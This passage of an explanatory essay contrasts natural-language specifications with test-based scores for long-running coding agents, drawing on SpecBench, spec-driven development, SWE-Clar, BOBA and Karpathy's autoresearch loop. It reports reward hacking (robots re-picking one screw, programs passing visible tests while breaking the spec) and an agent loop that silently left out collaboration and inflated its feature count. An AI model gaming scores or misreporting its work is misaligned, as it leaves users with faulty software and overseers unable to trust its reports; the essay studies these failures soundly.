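# Specifying objectives for long-horizon autonomous agents: why a natural-language specification differs from a loss function

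## What a specification says and what a loss function computes

People who give work to an AI agent usually describe what they want in ordinary words, such as a program that imports contacts, a database that answers certain queries, or a compiler for the C language. The agent then works for hours or weeks with little supervision, and it needs some way to tell whether it is making progress. The description alone is not enough, because someone has to read it and compare it with the work. Developers therefore add a procedure that returns a number, most often the share of automated tests that the program passes, and the agent works to raise that number. Ideally, whichever of two results fits the description better also scores higher. Often it does not, and much of the research on directing long-running agents concerns what happens then.

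### Agents, harnesses and long tasks

An *agent* is a language model that acts as well as answers. It calls a tool, reads the result, edits a file, runs the tests, and continues until it produces something it reports as finished. A *harness* is the program that prompts the model, runs its tools and controls when it continues or stops. *The Coming Loop*, an essay on coding agents, describes harnesses that keep the work going after the model reports that it is done, by continuing the session, injecting another message, starting afresh or handing the task to another machine. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the model and harness as a unit, so evaluating "an agent" means evaluating both together.

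The harness's stopping rule is one place where the objective enters. *Make All Your Tokens (and Your Brainwork) Count* describes the key idea of agent loops as keeping an agent working until it satisfies a condition, such as achieving a product specification. Ordinary code cannot evaluate that condition, so the harness substitutes something else for the specification, such as another model's evaluation or a set of tests that must pass.

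A *long-horizon* task is a long one, and researchers measure length in at least two ways. One is human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The time horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's running time, which is typically several times shorter. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system counts as a long task because each fix exposes a new fault. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, put the best models of November 2026 at about a human working week. The scale is uneven, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time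 horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found the step from three minutes to thirty much easier than the step from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The other measure is the size of the finished program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000.

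METR built its time-horizon suite mostly from self-contained tasks with success criteria that a machine can check. Its headline figures therefore come from tasks whose writers had already made the score match the description as closely as they could. Performance dropped substantially when METR judged results holistically instead of by algorithm. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the measurements to include longer and more open-ended tasks. Models lag on the ones that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

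### Specification, test suite, score, loss

A *specification*, or spec, is a description in ordinary language of how the finished thing should behave. It can be one sentence or a long document, and a one-sentence spec often grows into a long one. An engineer at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built a harness in which one model expands a short request into a full product specification, a second writes the program and a third judges it. The first model expanded a one-sentence request for a retro game maker into a specification of sixteen features. This was still too general to test, because the engineer wanted to keep out technical details that might be wrong and spread errors into everything built from them. Before each stretch of work, the building and judging models therefore agreed on a "contract" of checkable behaviours, which had 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

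A *test* runs the program on a fixed input and compares what comes out with what the test's writer expected. It passes or fails. A *test suite* is a collection of such tests. Call any version of the program a candidate, $c$, and let $t_i(c)$ be 1 if the candidate passes test $i$ and 0 if it fails. The pass rate over $n$ tests is then

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i(c).$$

The pass rate is a *score*, a number that a procedure computes for any candidate. A *loss function* is a score to be minimized, such as $1 - s(c)$, which is 1 minus the pass rate. In machine learning, the term usually refers to a formula for a neural network's error over its training examples, such as the average squared difference between its predictions and the right answers.

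Researchers distinguished between wanting something and scoring it before coding agents existed. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this distinction in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect as much of a numerical *reward* as it can. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she writes down. They separate the question of what the task is from the question of which signal conveys it to Bob, and suggest treating reward as an answer only to the second. They add that if Alice holds her task in mind as a natural-language description, reward may fail to convey it, because description and reward are at different levels of abstraction. Engineers make a similar distinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)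 lists defining a system's purpose separately from assessing whether the system meets its specification.

### An invented example: importing contacts

Suppose a specification reads "import a file of contacts and merge duplicates without losing data", and a developer has written ten tests for it.

Program A merges the duplicates and keeps every field. It fails one test because it leaves the merged list in the order of the original file, and that test requires alphabetical order. Program B keeps only the first phone number when it merges two entries for the same person. It passes all ten tests because none of the test files contains a person with two numbers.

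So $s(A) = 0.9$ and $s(B) = 1$, and any process that selects by pass rate alone will keep B, even though anyone who reads the sentence will keep A. The suite requires an order that nobody asked for and doesn't check for the one thing that the sentence forbids.

If A had instead left one pair of duplicates unmerged, both programs would break the specification, and a reader would have to decide which fault is worse. Most people would say losing a number is worse, because a user can delete a duplicate in a second but may never get the number back. That judgment relies on knowing what address books are for, since the specification doesn't rank the two faults.

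### Five differences

| Property | Specification | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Marks off acceptable results; seldom orders the rest | Orders all candidates, with ties |
| Interpretation | A reader interprets it at each judgement | Its author interprets the task once; a machine then repeats the procedure |
| Cases left out | The reader fills them in from context | They have no effect on the number |
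| Cost of one evaluation | A reader's time and attention | For tests, usually a little computing |
| Slightly better candidate | A reader may notice; no number changes | Smooth for many training losses, stepwise for tests |

The difference in ranking can force Alice to state preferences she doesn't have. One way Abel and colleagues formalise a task is as a set of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. They then ask whether a reward can express such a set. In one of their small examples, an agent chooses action 1 or action 2 in each of two states, and every combination is acceptable except action 2 in both. In the environment they construct, any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the forbidden one equally good too. Alice can still exclude it by giving action 2 a lower reward than action 1 in each state, but then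 the acceptable policies no longer tie, and the one that takes action 1 in both states earns the most. She wanted only to forbid one combination, but her reward also ranks the permitted ones, and a reward-maximising Bob will act on that ranking.

This result concerns rewards that depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a reward to express a given ordering of policies. A score computed on a whole finished program does not have this limitation, since it could in principle return 1 for every acceptable program and 0 for every other. The practical difficulty is writing a procedure that tells the two apart.

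Writing that procedure requires interpreting the specification. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same initial specification and come away with different ideas about edge cases, and recommends a suite of evaluations to resolve the ambiguity. This is useful, but as the contacts example shows, the suite enforces whichever interpretation its writer happened to have. Tests like the alphabetical one also occur in practice. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, found tests that required a script to be in a particular location that the task had never mentioned, so an agent could follow its instructions and fail. Anthropic also describes a flight-booking task that the model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" after it found a loophole in the airline's policy and so reached a better solution for the customer. A person reading the request could have recognised that the solution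 was better, but the grading procedure could not.

Every specification leaves cases out, and human teams used to fill them in largely without noticing. Reviewers spotted edge cases, testers tried paths that nobody had described, and, according to O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development*, a senior engineer kept half the real requirements in his head. Agents build so fast that a plausible system can exist before anyone has agreed on what it should do. A reader who finds a gap in the text can still ask about it or guess sensibly, but a test suite can't distinguish two programs that differ only on inputs it doesn't contain. Their pass rates are identical, and the agent is likely to produce whichever program is easier. *Agent-Native Software Engineering*, written by a developer who maintains several projects of more than 100,000 lines, reports cases from daily use in which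 the agent passes every existing test but breaks a business rule that no test encodes, a failure that Program B shows in simplified form.

None of this would matter much if we could quickly and cheaply judge every candidate against the specification. Anthropic compares three kinds of grader. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Models can handle open-ended work, but they cost more, vary between runs and need calibration against people. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. In one experiment by the Anthropic engineer who built the harness for long runs, a judging model clicked through each version of a web page before writing a critique. Runs had five to fifteen rounds and took up to four hours, so a four-hour run averaged at least sixteen minutes per round, including building time. By contrast, a small test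 suite may finish in seconds, so an agent can run it after every edit.

The remaining property concerns small improvements. With ten tests, the pass rate moves in steps of 0.1, and each test is all or nothing, so a program one character away from correct gets the same 0 as an empty file. Graders can give partial credit instead. Anthropic distinguishes binary scoring, where every check must pass, from weighted scoring, where the combined marks must reach a threshold. Partial credit gives more guidance along the way, but it also lets a candidate make up for a serious fault with several small successes. This trade-off arises because a score serves two purposes, a distinction Abel and colleagues trace to earlier work by Sorg. It defines the task and provides "bread crumbs" that guide the learner toward completing it, and a score can do one well without doing the other.

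A specification provides no such path to follow, though a reader can often tell that a draft has improved. The reader's judgment of whether a draft has improved can also differ from a numerical score. In the web-page experiment, the judging model's scores generally rose from round to round, but the engineer at Anthropic regularly preferred a middle version to the last.

### What it means to descend

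A flawed score does no harm until something acts on it. An *optimiser* is any process that changes candidates to improve a score, and three quite different optimisers can use the same test suite as their score. People describe all three as descending, or as climbing when the goal is to maximise the score, but only training does so in the mathematical sense.

Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix how it behaves. Given a smooth loss $L$ over the weights $\theta$, the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the other way:

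$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_k),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This needs a slope. A pass/fail test has none, because its result stays constant under most small changes to a program and then jumps. Reinforcement learning gets round the difficulty by working on the model's average pass rate over many attempts, which does vary smoothly with the weights. What training changes goes with the model into every later task.

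A search loop chooses among finished candidates without changing the weights. The simplest version keeps the best candidate so far. Given a current candidate $c_k$ and a new one $c'$, it moves to $c'$ if $s(c') > s(c_k)$ and otherwise keeps $c_k$. Under this rule the loss $1 - s$ never rises, though it can stay flat for any number of steps between drops. The rule doesn't indicate which changes would improve a candidate, so something else has to propose good ones. Zhao and colleagues compared three search loops. Autoresearch follows a single chain of revisions and keeps the best candidate on the visible tests, so given program A and then program B, it would keep B. AIDE grows a tree of candidates and expands the most promising. Linear revises one candidate repeatedly and returns the final version, so its score can get worse.

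An agent that reads test results while it works is also an optimiser, though neither a gradient nor a selection rule steers it. *The Loop Is the Easy Part* separates validation, which accepts or rejects, from the information an agent needs to make a repair. For example, a compiler error about a mismatched function signature shows the model where to look and what to change. *Code as a Trained Output* calls the agent a fixed optimiser over code, a discrete and combinatorial space, and compares its procedure to local search methods such as simulated annealing, which try changes near the current solution and sometimes accept a worse one. An agent's score may likewise fall for an hour during a rewrite and then recover. But simulated annealing proposes changes at random, whereas an agent bases them on its understanding, right or wrong, of an error message. "Descent" is a loose term for this process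 and means only that the edits tend to end with more tests passing.

The three also receive different information. The training update and the selection rule receive only the number as information about what the developer wanted. The agent also receives the text of the specification, so it can read "without losing data" and keep the second phone number even though no test checks for it. *SpecBench* runs combine these optimisers by having an already trained model write code inside a search loop. The agent may therefore follow the specification faithfully, and the loop may still discard its work for a candidate that passes one more test.

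### Measuring the gap

To find out how far a pass rate overstates success, researchers write more tests than they show. *Visible tests* are those whose results the agent can see and work against. *Held-out tests* check the same specification, and the agent never sees them. Zhao and colleagues define the gap for a candidate as

$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{visible}}(c) - s_{\text{held-out}}(c).$$

In the benchmark, the visible tests exercise one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires to work together. For a database, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out query does both at once. Each task comes with a reference program that passes every test in both suites, which proves that the held-out tests can be passed.

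To see how to read the number, suppose that in the contacts example the developer writes ten held-out tests from the same sentence. Three of them include a person with two phone numbers, and none checks the order of the list. Suppose also that there are two more programs besides A and B. C crashes on startup, and D handles phone numbers correctly but drops every contact's photograph, which neither test suite checks.

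| Program | Visible | Held-out | Gap (percentage points) | Meets the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keeps everything, unsorted | 90% | 100% | −10 | Yes |
| B: drops second phone numbers | 100% | 70% | +30 | No |
| C: crashes | 0% | 0% | 0 | No |
| D: drops photographs | 100% | 100% | 0 | No |

B's gap exposes it. C shows that a gap of zero is meaningless without the pass rates. The gap also doesn't measure motive. Zhao and colleagues call it the "reward hacking gap", and reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. Yet the most common failure they describe is a program whose parts work separately but break in combination, which they say is not deliberate. A large gap shows that the visible score overstated how well the program works, but finding out why requires looking at the code.

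Program D is the harder case, because held-out tests are only a sample of what the specification requires. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their test suite is finite and that a small gap does not prove a program correct. If someone drew $n$ tests at random from everything that users will ever do, a program that fails a share $p$ of all uses would pass every test with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $n = 93$, the average number of held-out tests per task in *SpecBench*, that probability falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 3.2%, so passing all 93 would be good evidence of a failure rate no higher than that.

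People write tests by thinking of cases, and they can miss whole categories. Claude Opus 4.6, under human supervision, wrote a 186,000-line C compiler that was developed against the GCC torture suite. Compiler makers widely use this suite of more than 900 C programs to check their work. The compiler passes the full suite, but it also accepts programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The suite consists of valid programs, so running ten times as many of them would not have revealed the fault. Zhao and colleagues found it because their held-out tests for the compiler task happened to include 61 invalid programs.

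## The case for steering agents by a written specification

Advocates of written specifications rely on agents to follow the text even where no test checks their work. They want people to maintain the specification and agents to produce code from it, with tests used only to check that the two agree. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes this as a move from code to intent as "the source of truth". AI Engineer's *The New Code* summarises a 2025 talk in which Sean Grove of OpenAI compared keeping generated code without the instructions behind it to keeping a compiled program and throwing away its source. The Decoder's *Code is just a lossy projection of intent* quotes Grove's description of code as only a "lossy projection" of what people wanted.

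### What prose can carry

The most general argument comes from reinforcement learning. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, imagine robots assembling furniture. An engineer awards points for picking up a screw, and the robots collect points by picking up the same screw and dropping it again. The engineer wanted them to "collaborate efficiently", which to a person means little wasted effort, a sensible division of work, smooth handoffs and recovery from mistakes. A typical reward is a weighted sum,

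$$r = w_1\cdot\text{task completion} + w_2\cdot\text{collision penalty} + \dots,$$

and anything without a term in the sum has no effect on what the robots learn. Su and colleagues argue that a language model already knows a good deal about efficient collaboration, so it can supply what the engineer forgot. They also expect a description to transfer better than a set of weights. An instruction to minimise collisions while maximising throughput makes sense for two robots or twenty, in a warehouse or a hospital. And a manager who can't read a reward function can read that instruction and object to it.

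Su and colleagues' main evidence is Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 wrote reward functions from a task description and the simulator's code. Its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 robotics tasks. This is good evidence that a model can interpret a description, but Eureka turns the description into a score, and the robots learn only from that score. The five experiments that would test the paper's claims, including whether one description works across warehouses, patrols and traffic, are still proposals. They also concede that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping, and that different models may write quite different rewards from it.

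Coding agents suit the argument better because they read the description while they work, but they still have to guess at whatever it leaves out. GitHub, an advocate of the approach, notes that a request such as "add photo sharing to my app" leaves potentially thousands of requirements unstated. A model will make reasonable assumptions about them, but some will be wrong, and the developer may not find out until late in the work. GitHub therefore recommends writing more down before the coding starts.

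### From description to code

This way of working is called *spec-driven development*. It is usually contrasted with *vibe coding*, in which a developer makes a request in a chat, looks at the result and asks for changes. The request is lost with the chat, and Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) warns that the code becomes the specification by default. Spec Kit, GitHub's open-source toolkit, instead divides the work into four phases, and a person checks the result of each before the next begins.

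1. **Specify.** The developer describes what to build and why, and the agent expands this into a full specification of who will use the program and what counts as success. For the contacts importer, this is the point at which someone should notice that a person can have two phone numbers.
2. **Plan.** The developer adds technical constraints, such as the programming language, existing systems and security rules. The agent writes a technical plan.
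3. **Tasks.** The agent splits the plan into pieces that it can build and test separately. "Build authentication" becomes, for example, a registration endpoint that validates email addresses.
4. **Implement.** The agent works through the tasks, and the developer reviews small changes.

Each phase leaves a text file for the next, which lets a harness start every task in a fresh session that reads what it needs from disk. Models become less reliable as their input grows, so a short session with the right files can do better than a long one that has accumulated everything.

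When the result is wrong, the developer corrects the specification and regenerates the plan and code. *Spec-Driven Development*, Spec Kit's manifesto, defines debugging as fixing the specifications that generate incorrect code. Some approaches rely less on the specification. Piskala (2026), in a guide also called *Spec-Driven Development*, distinguishes three: in *spec-first* work, the text guides the initial build; in *spec-anchored* work, developers maintain text and code together; and in *spec-as-source* work, they edit only the text.

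Practice is looser than any of these. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and collected 470,795 specification files from public code repositories, nearly all first committed in 2025 or later. In a filtered sample of 266 active projects, 81.5% of the files had a single recorded commit, although renaming a file hides its earlier history. Most tool users read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. They also described two ways that text and code stop matching. If the text sets a session to expire after 30 minutes and the agent writes 60, the agent has drifted. If 60 later becomes the intended value and nobody updates the text, the text has decayed. An automated check can find the mismatch, but a person has to decide whether the text or the code is wrong.

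Most of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed found that agents worked more reliably from a specification, though they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same months. One team that compared the method with direct prompting reported that it used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long, and the team could not prove that the code was better. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from making the developer think before delegating, in which case writing a specification would help even if the agent never saw it. They propose testing this by having people write specifications and withholding them from the agent, which nobody seems to have done yet.

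### A word processor without a ruler

Sam Schillace, who co-founded the online word processor Writely, has taken the method much further than most. In Microsoft's *How my dev machine built 1,111 word-processing features*, he describes a loop that read a state file, chose the next thing to build, built and tested it, and began again with a clean context. In 39 days it ran 565 sessions and wrote about 350,000 lines of a collaborative word processor. "The spec is the product," Schillace writes, and the machine is a loop that executes it. The architecture specification was 947 lines long and took about an hour of conversation, which he considers the most valuable hour of the project. An earlier attempt had a clean design and 486 passing tests but worked for only one user at a time. The model had left out collaboration without reporting it, and adding it afterwards broke the editor.

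After 534 sessions the loop reported 1,111 finished features. Many were obscure properties of Word's file format, each counted separately. The ruler that sets the margins had been on the list of candidates for 22 sessions in a row, but the loop had never chosen it. There was always another file-format property to add, and each one passed review and raised the count, whereas the ruler was ambiguous and might fail. The ratio of test code to program code was also twice what the loop's target allowed.

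This is one engineer's account of one project, but it supports the advocates on an important point. The written design kept a large program coherent across hundreds of sessions that each started without memory. It did much less to set priorities, which prose is supposed to convey better than a number. The text didn't rank the many permitted tasks, and a feature counter ended up determining their order. An advocate could answer that Schillace should have written down that the ruler mattered more. He more or less agrees, since he advises imitators to step in and say which feature matters.

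### When a specification becomes code

Writing down every such detail has its own problem. Gabriella Gonzalez, a Haskell programmer, argues in Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that a text precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to turn into code, or something very like it. Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI publishes its specification and invites readers to have an agent build it in any language. Gonzalez found lists of database fields in the document, algorithms in near-code, and a formula for the delay before retry number $a$:

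$$d(a) = \min(10{,}000\cdot 2^{a-1},\ 300{,}000)\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

The program waits 10 seconds before the first retry, then 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds before the next four, and five minutes before each one after that. Even with this much detail in the specification, the Haskell version Claude Code built had several bugs. When it ran without errors, it made no progress on a request to create an empty repository.

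If any pattern of growing delays will do, "wait longer after each failure" is a sufficient specification, and a capable model will choose something sensible. A formula for the delays is necessary only if someone cares about their exact lengths, perhaps because another service blocks clients that retry too soon. So a specification has to be as precise as code about the things that matter exactly, and it can stay vague about the rest. Symphony's document is about one sixth the length of OpenAI's own implementation, which suggests that a fair amount can be left vague. The failed build was a single attempt, in March 2026, so it is weak evidence about what agents can do now.

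Still, practitioners drift in the direction Gonzalez describes. Toolmakers tell people not to specify how something should be built, yet Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of specifications in their sample contain implementation detail. Three quarters of those include details such as classes, functions, file paths or library versions. Developers add this detail when they don't trust the agent or when it can't know a company's internal systems. The detail goes out of date whenever someone reorganises the code, even if the program behaves the same.

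Gonzalez also complains that people who adopt specifications to save time will write them carelessly. O'Reilly's article raises the same concern and recommends reviewing the specification before any coding, for instance by asking another agent how a program could satisfy the text and still violate its intent. It also recommends matching the amount of detail to the work, since data transformations benefit from a lot of detail, while exploratory work needs boundaries more than prescribed outcomes.

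The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had made a more basic objection decades earlier, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He argued that letting people instruct machines in English could increase the work for both, because communicating across an interface is also work. Advocates had assumed it would move work from the person to the machine. Dijkstra valued formal notations because a few simple rules exclude "all sorts of nonsense" that people can hardly avoid in ordinary language. He thought that what we call the naturalness of our native languages is largely the ease of making statements whose nonsense isn't obvious. His example was mathematics, which he said advanced only once it had symbols.

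Haldar, in *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, thinks that Dijkstra would have been wrong about today's practice. This is plausible because Dijkstra was imagining a machine that executed English directly, whereas a coding agent translates the English into a formal language, and a compiler still rejects the errors it can detect. But the compiler checks only the code. If the specification requires both that merging never loses data and that each contact has one phone number, the agent will pick one of the two requirements and the program will still compile.

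### The questions an unattended agent doesn't ask

A human contractor who noticed that contradiction would probably ask about it, but an agent working overnight often has nobody to ask. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies research agents, sorts their responses to a vague query into three kinds: asking, stating an assumption and carrying on, and showing no sign of having noticed the vagueness. The difference between the last two is considerable in long unattended work, because a wrong assumption written in a file is easy to find and correct, while one the agent made without noticing may be discovered only when a user loses a phone number.

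In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much missing requirements lower agents' pass rates. They built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and gave agents an incomplete initial request. A second model, which knew the full requirements, played the client. The agent could ask it any number of questions, but only before starting to build. A task counted as passed only if every acceptance test passed. For two models, they compared results under this arrangement with results when the agent could ask no questions and when it had the complete requirements from the start.

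| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The low figures without questions are evidence against the idea that capable models can fill in what a specification leaves out. They somewhat exaggerate the problem, because the missing details included how to invoke the program and what input it should accept, and even a model with good judgment can't reliably guess the answer a test expects. But real clients have requirements of this sort too. Even a model that can guess what most businesses want from a booking system can't guess a particular business's refund rules.

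Asking questions recovered more than half of the difference, which supports the advocates' case, since spec-driven development puts those questions before the coding. The original conversations between clients and freelancers also support it. When requirements emerged after the initial request, on average 69.2% of them came up in the first quarter of the exchange. However, the simulated client had complete requirements from the start, while the practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed often worked out what they wanted as they saw the software take shape. Even with complete requirements, both models failed at least a quarter of the tasks. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% after asking questions.

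Researchers are also training agents to ask better questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that asking more questions often had no benefit or made results worse. Its trained model matched GPT-5 with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, by focusing on relevant questions that the user could answer. *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour. It found more of the necessary questions than the Claude Code and OpenHands harnesses did with the same model. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across clear and vague instructions, it correctly judged whether a question was needed about 84% of the time, and other methods that asked at a similar rate were noticeably less accurate.

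### Systems that keep growing

Kent Beck, who developed extreme programming, raises a different objection. *Earn And Learn* distinguishes a Finish Line Game, in which someone wants a particular program and then stops, from a Compounding Game, in which each finished piece pays for the next. Specifications suit the Finish Line Game. In the Compounding Game, a developer also has to preserve what Beck calls "futures", meaning what the code still makes it possible to add. In his experience, agents do this poorly, and the system eventually becomes too complex for them to change. A better description of the next feature doesn't help, because the problem is in the existing code. The task list in Schillace's loop included regular refactoring, which might help, but his account gives no measure of how well it worked.

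Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, provide a more systematic test. They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. For each request, a model wrote a specification from the tests that the original developers had added. The agent saw the specification but never the tests. It handled each request in a fresh session, starting from the code left by the previous request, and received no feedback on its submissions. Ten models attempted every chain eight times.

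The specifications were screened unusually carefully. Models from three families compared each text with the hidden tests, and all three had to accept the same wording. The first round shows how hard it is to describe even a small change completely. Although a strong model had written the texts with the tests in view, the three agreed on only 74.6% of them and listed 8,539 missing requirements in the rest. Models rewrote most of those texts, and the researchers discarded the others. The final specifications also partly support Gonzalez. Although the instructions forbade describing the implementation, the median specification had 493 words, while the median change added 50 lines of code.

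Starting from the developers' own code, the models completed about 95% of single requests. Working through the chains on their own, they finished with all hidden tests passing in 51% of attempts on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Much of that drop comes from compounding, since an agent that succeeds at each of 20 independent requests with probability 0.95 succeeds at all of them with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The models got through 39% of attempts without failing a request or breaking an earlier test. More attempts than that ended with all tests passing because agents sometimes fixed their earlier mistakes.

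The arithmetic doesn't account for how failures led to more failures. After an agent unknowingly submitted faulty work, it was more likely to fail the next request. To rule out that the next request was simply harder, Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' code. The models then failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often, although for one model the difference could be chance.

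Beck would explain this by saying that agents write code that is hard to build on. Cuadron and Gupta tested this by comparing agent-written code that had passed every hidden test with the developers' code at the same point. Success on the next request differed by between −3.6 and +0.8 points, depending on the model. So in this comparison, correct agent code was about as easy to build on as human code. But the comparison covered at most 14 requests, and the median project began with a few hundred lines, so the projects may not have reached the stage Beck has in mind.

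The most common failure was that the agent carried out the new request but broke something that already worked. A model classified the failures and put 44% of the chains' first failures in this group. The broken behaviour usually came from an earlier request in the same chain, which the agent had implemented in a session it could no longer remember.

This also makes BOBA an incomplete test of spec-driven development, which would have kept the earlier specifications on disk for the new session to read. Even that may not have been enough. In another set of runs, the agent worked through the whole chain in one conversation, so the earlier requests stayed in its context, and it received a message whenever its work failed. Between 22% and 59% of projects, depending on the model, still ended incomplete. Leaving the developers' tests for earlier requests in the repository helped a little, raising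 success on the next request by 4 to 5 points for two models.

The screening did not remove every fault in the specifications either. Another model re-examined the doubtful failures by running the code, and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failed requests, about one in six, to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. These labels are rough, because two model judges had agreed on the exact cause only 55% of the time in an earlier exercise, and no human has audited the specifications. Some other model or attempt had succeeded on nearly all the re-examined requests, so the specifications were usually good enough for a lucky or careful model to succeed.

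For most of the other failures, the text was adequate and the agent didn't notice that its work fell short. A second agent would not reliably have noticed either. When the ten models reviewed finished implementations, seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong ones, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. But telling the agent only that verification had failed, and giving it one chance to repair the work, raised average completion from 51% to 59%. One round of feedback that named the failing tests helped about as much as three rounds that didn't.

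## The case for steering agents by a score

The agents in BOBA did better once they learned that their work had failed, and people who prefer to steer agents by a score rely on this effect. An agent that gets a number after every attempt can learn by trial and error which changes help, so nobody has to describe a good solution in advance.

### Verifiability

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, argues in *Verifiability* that hand-written programs automate what people can specify step by step, while neural networks automate what people can verify, because training needs only an objective and enough attempts. In his account, a task is verifiable to the extent that an AI can "practice" it. This requires an environment that is resettable, so that a new attempt can begin; efficient, so that the AI can make many attempts; and rewardable, meaning that some automated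 process can score each one.

The contacts importer meets all three conditions, because a harness can restore the original file instantly, run thousands of attempts overnight and score each with tests. Planning a city's bus routes meets none of them unless someone builds a good simulator.

Karpathy uses this to explain why models advance quickly in mathematics and code but more slowly in work that combines strategy, context and common sense. In the *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026) of a later talk, he adds that a skill also depends on what AI companies choose to train. He attributes the large improvement in chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to someone at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data. So models can do badly at a task that is easy to verify because nobody has trained them on it.

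The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, makes a bolder claim. He starts from tasks like sudoku, where finding a solution is slow and checking one is trivial. His "verifier's law" holds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Ideally, such a task has five properties:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
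- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions as well as accept or reject them.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which have the first four properties. But he notes that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore support the claim that AI solves tasks that are easy to check, but they include few of the hard-to-check tasks needed to show how much checkability matters.

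### Keep or revert

Karpathy released a small working example, called autoresearch, in March 2026. An agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model. It may edit that code but not the file that evaluates the result, and a third file gives it instructions in plain language. The economist Minchul Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, writes this kind of loop out as an algorithm. With autoresearch's time limit added, it runs as follows:

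1. Run the evaluator on the starting program and record the score. This program is the current best.
2. Have the agent read the log of earlier attempts and edit the current best.
3. Run the evaluator on the edited program, with a fixed time limit.
4. If the score has improved, make the edited program the current best. If it hasn't, or the program crashed, go back to the previous one.
5. Add the attempt, its score and the outcome to the log. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

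The log makes the proposals better than random ones, since the agent can read which ideas have already failed.

*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy left the loop running for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these made training a larger model 11% faster. Only one experiment in 35 led to an improvement, but this hardly mattered because each took only a few minutes of computing. The method would be impractical if a person had to read and judge every proposal. Karpathy concluded that a swarm of agents could do the same for any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a more efficient proxy, such as the results of training a smaller network.

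Some critics replied that AutoML, the automated tuning of machine-learning systems, had done this for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from previous experiments. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) partly supports him. An agent that could change only settings and model architecture reached 0.98 times the result engineers had achieved by hand. An agent that could also rewrite the code reached 1.10 times the engineers' result, but more iterations did not improve it further.

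### Learning from passes and failures

Autoresearch does not change the agent's own weights, but a score can also be used to train the agent. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), calls training on automatically verifiable rewards the major new stage of model training in 2025. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program compares the attempts with one another.

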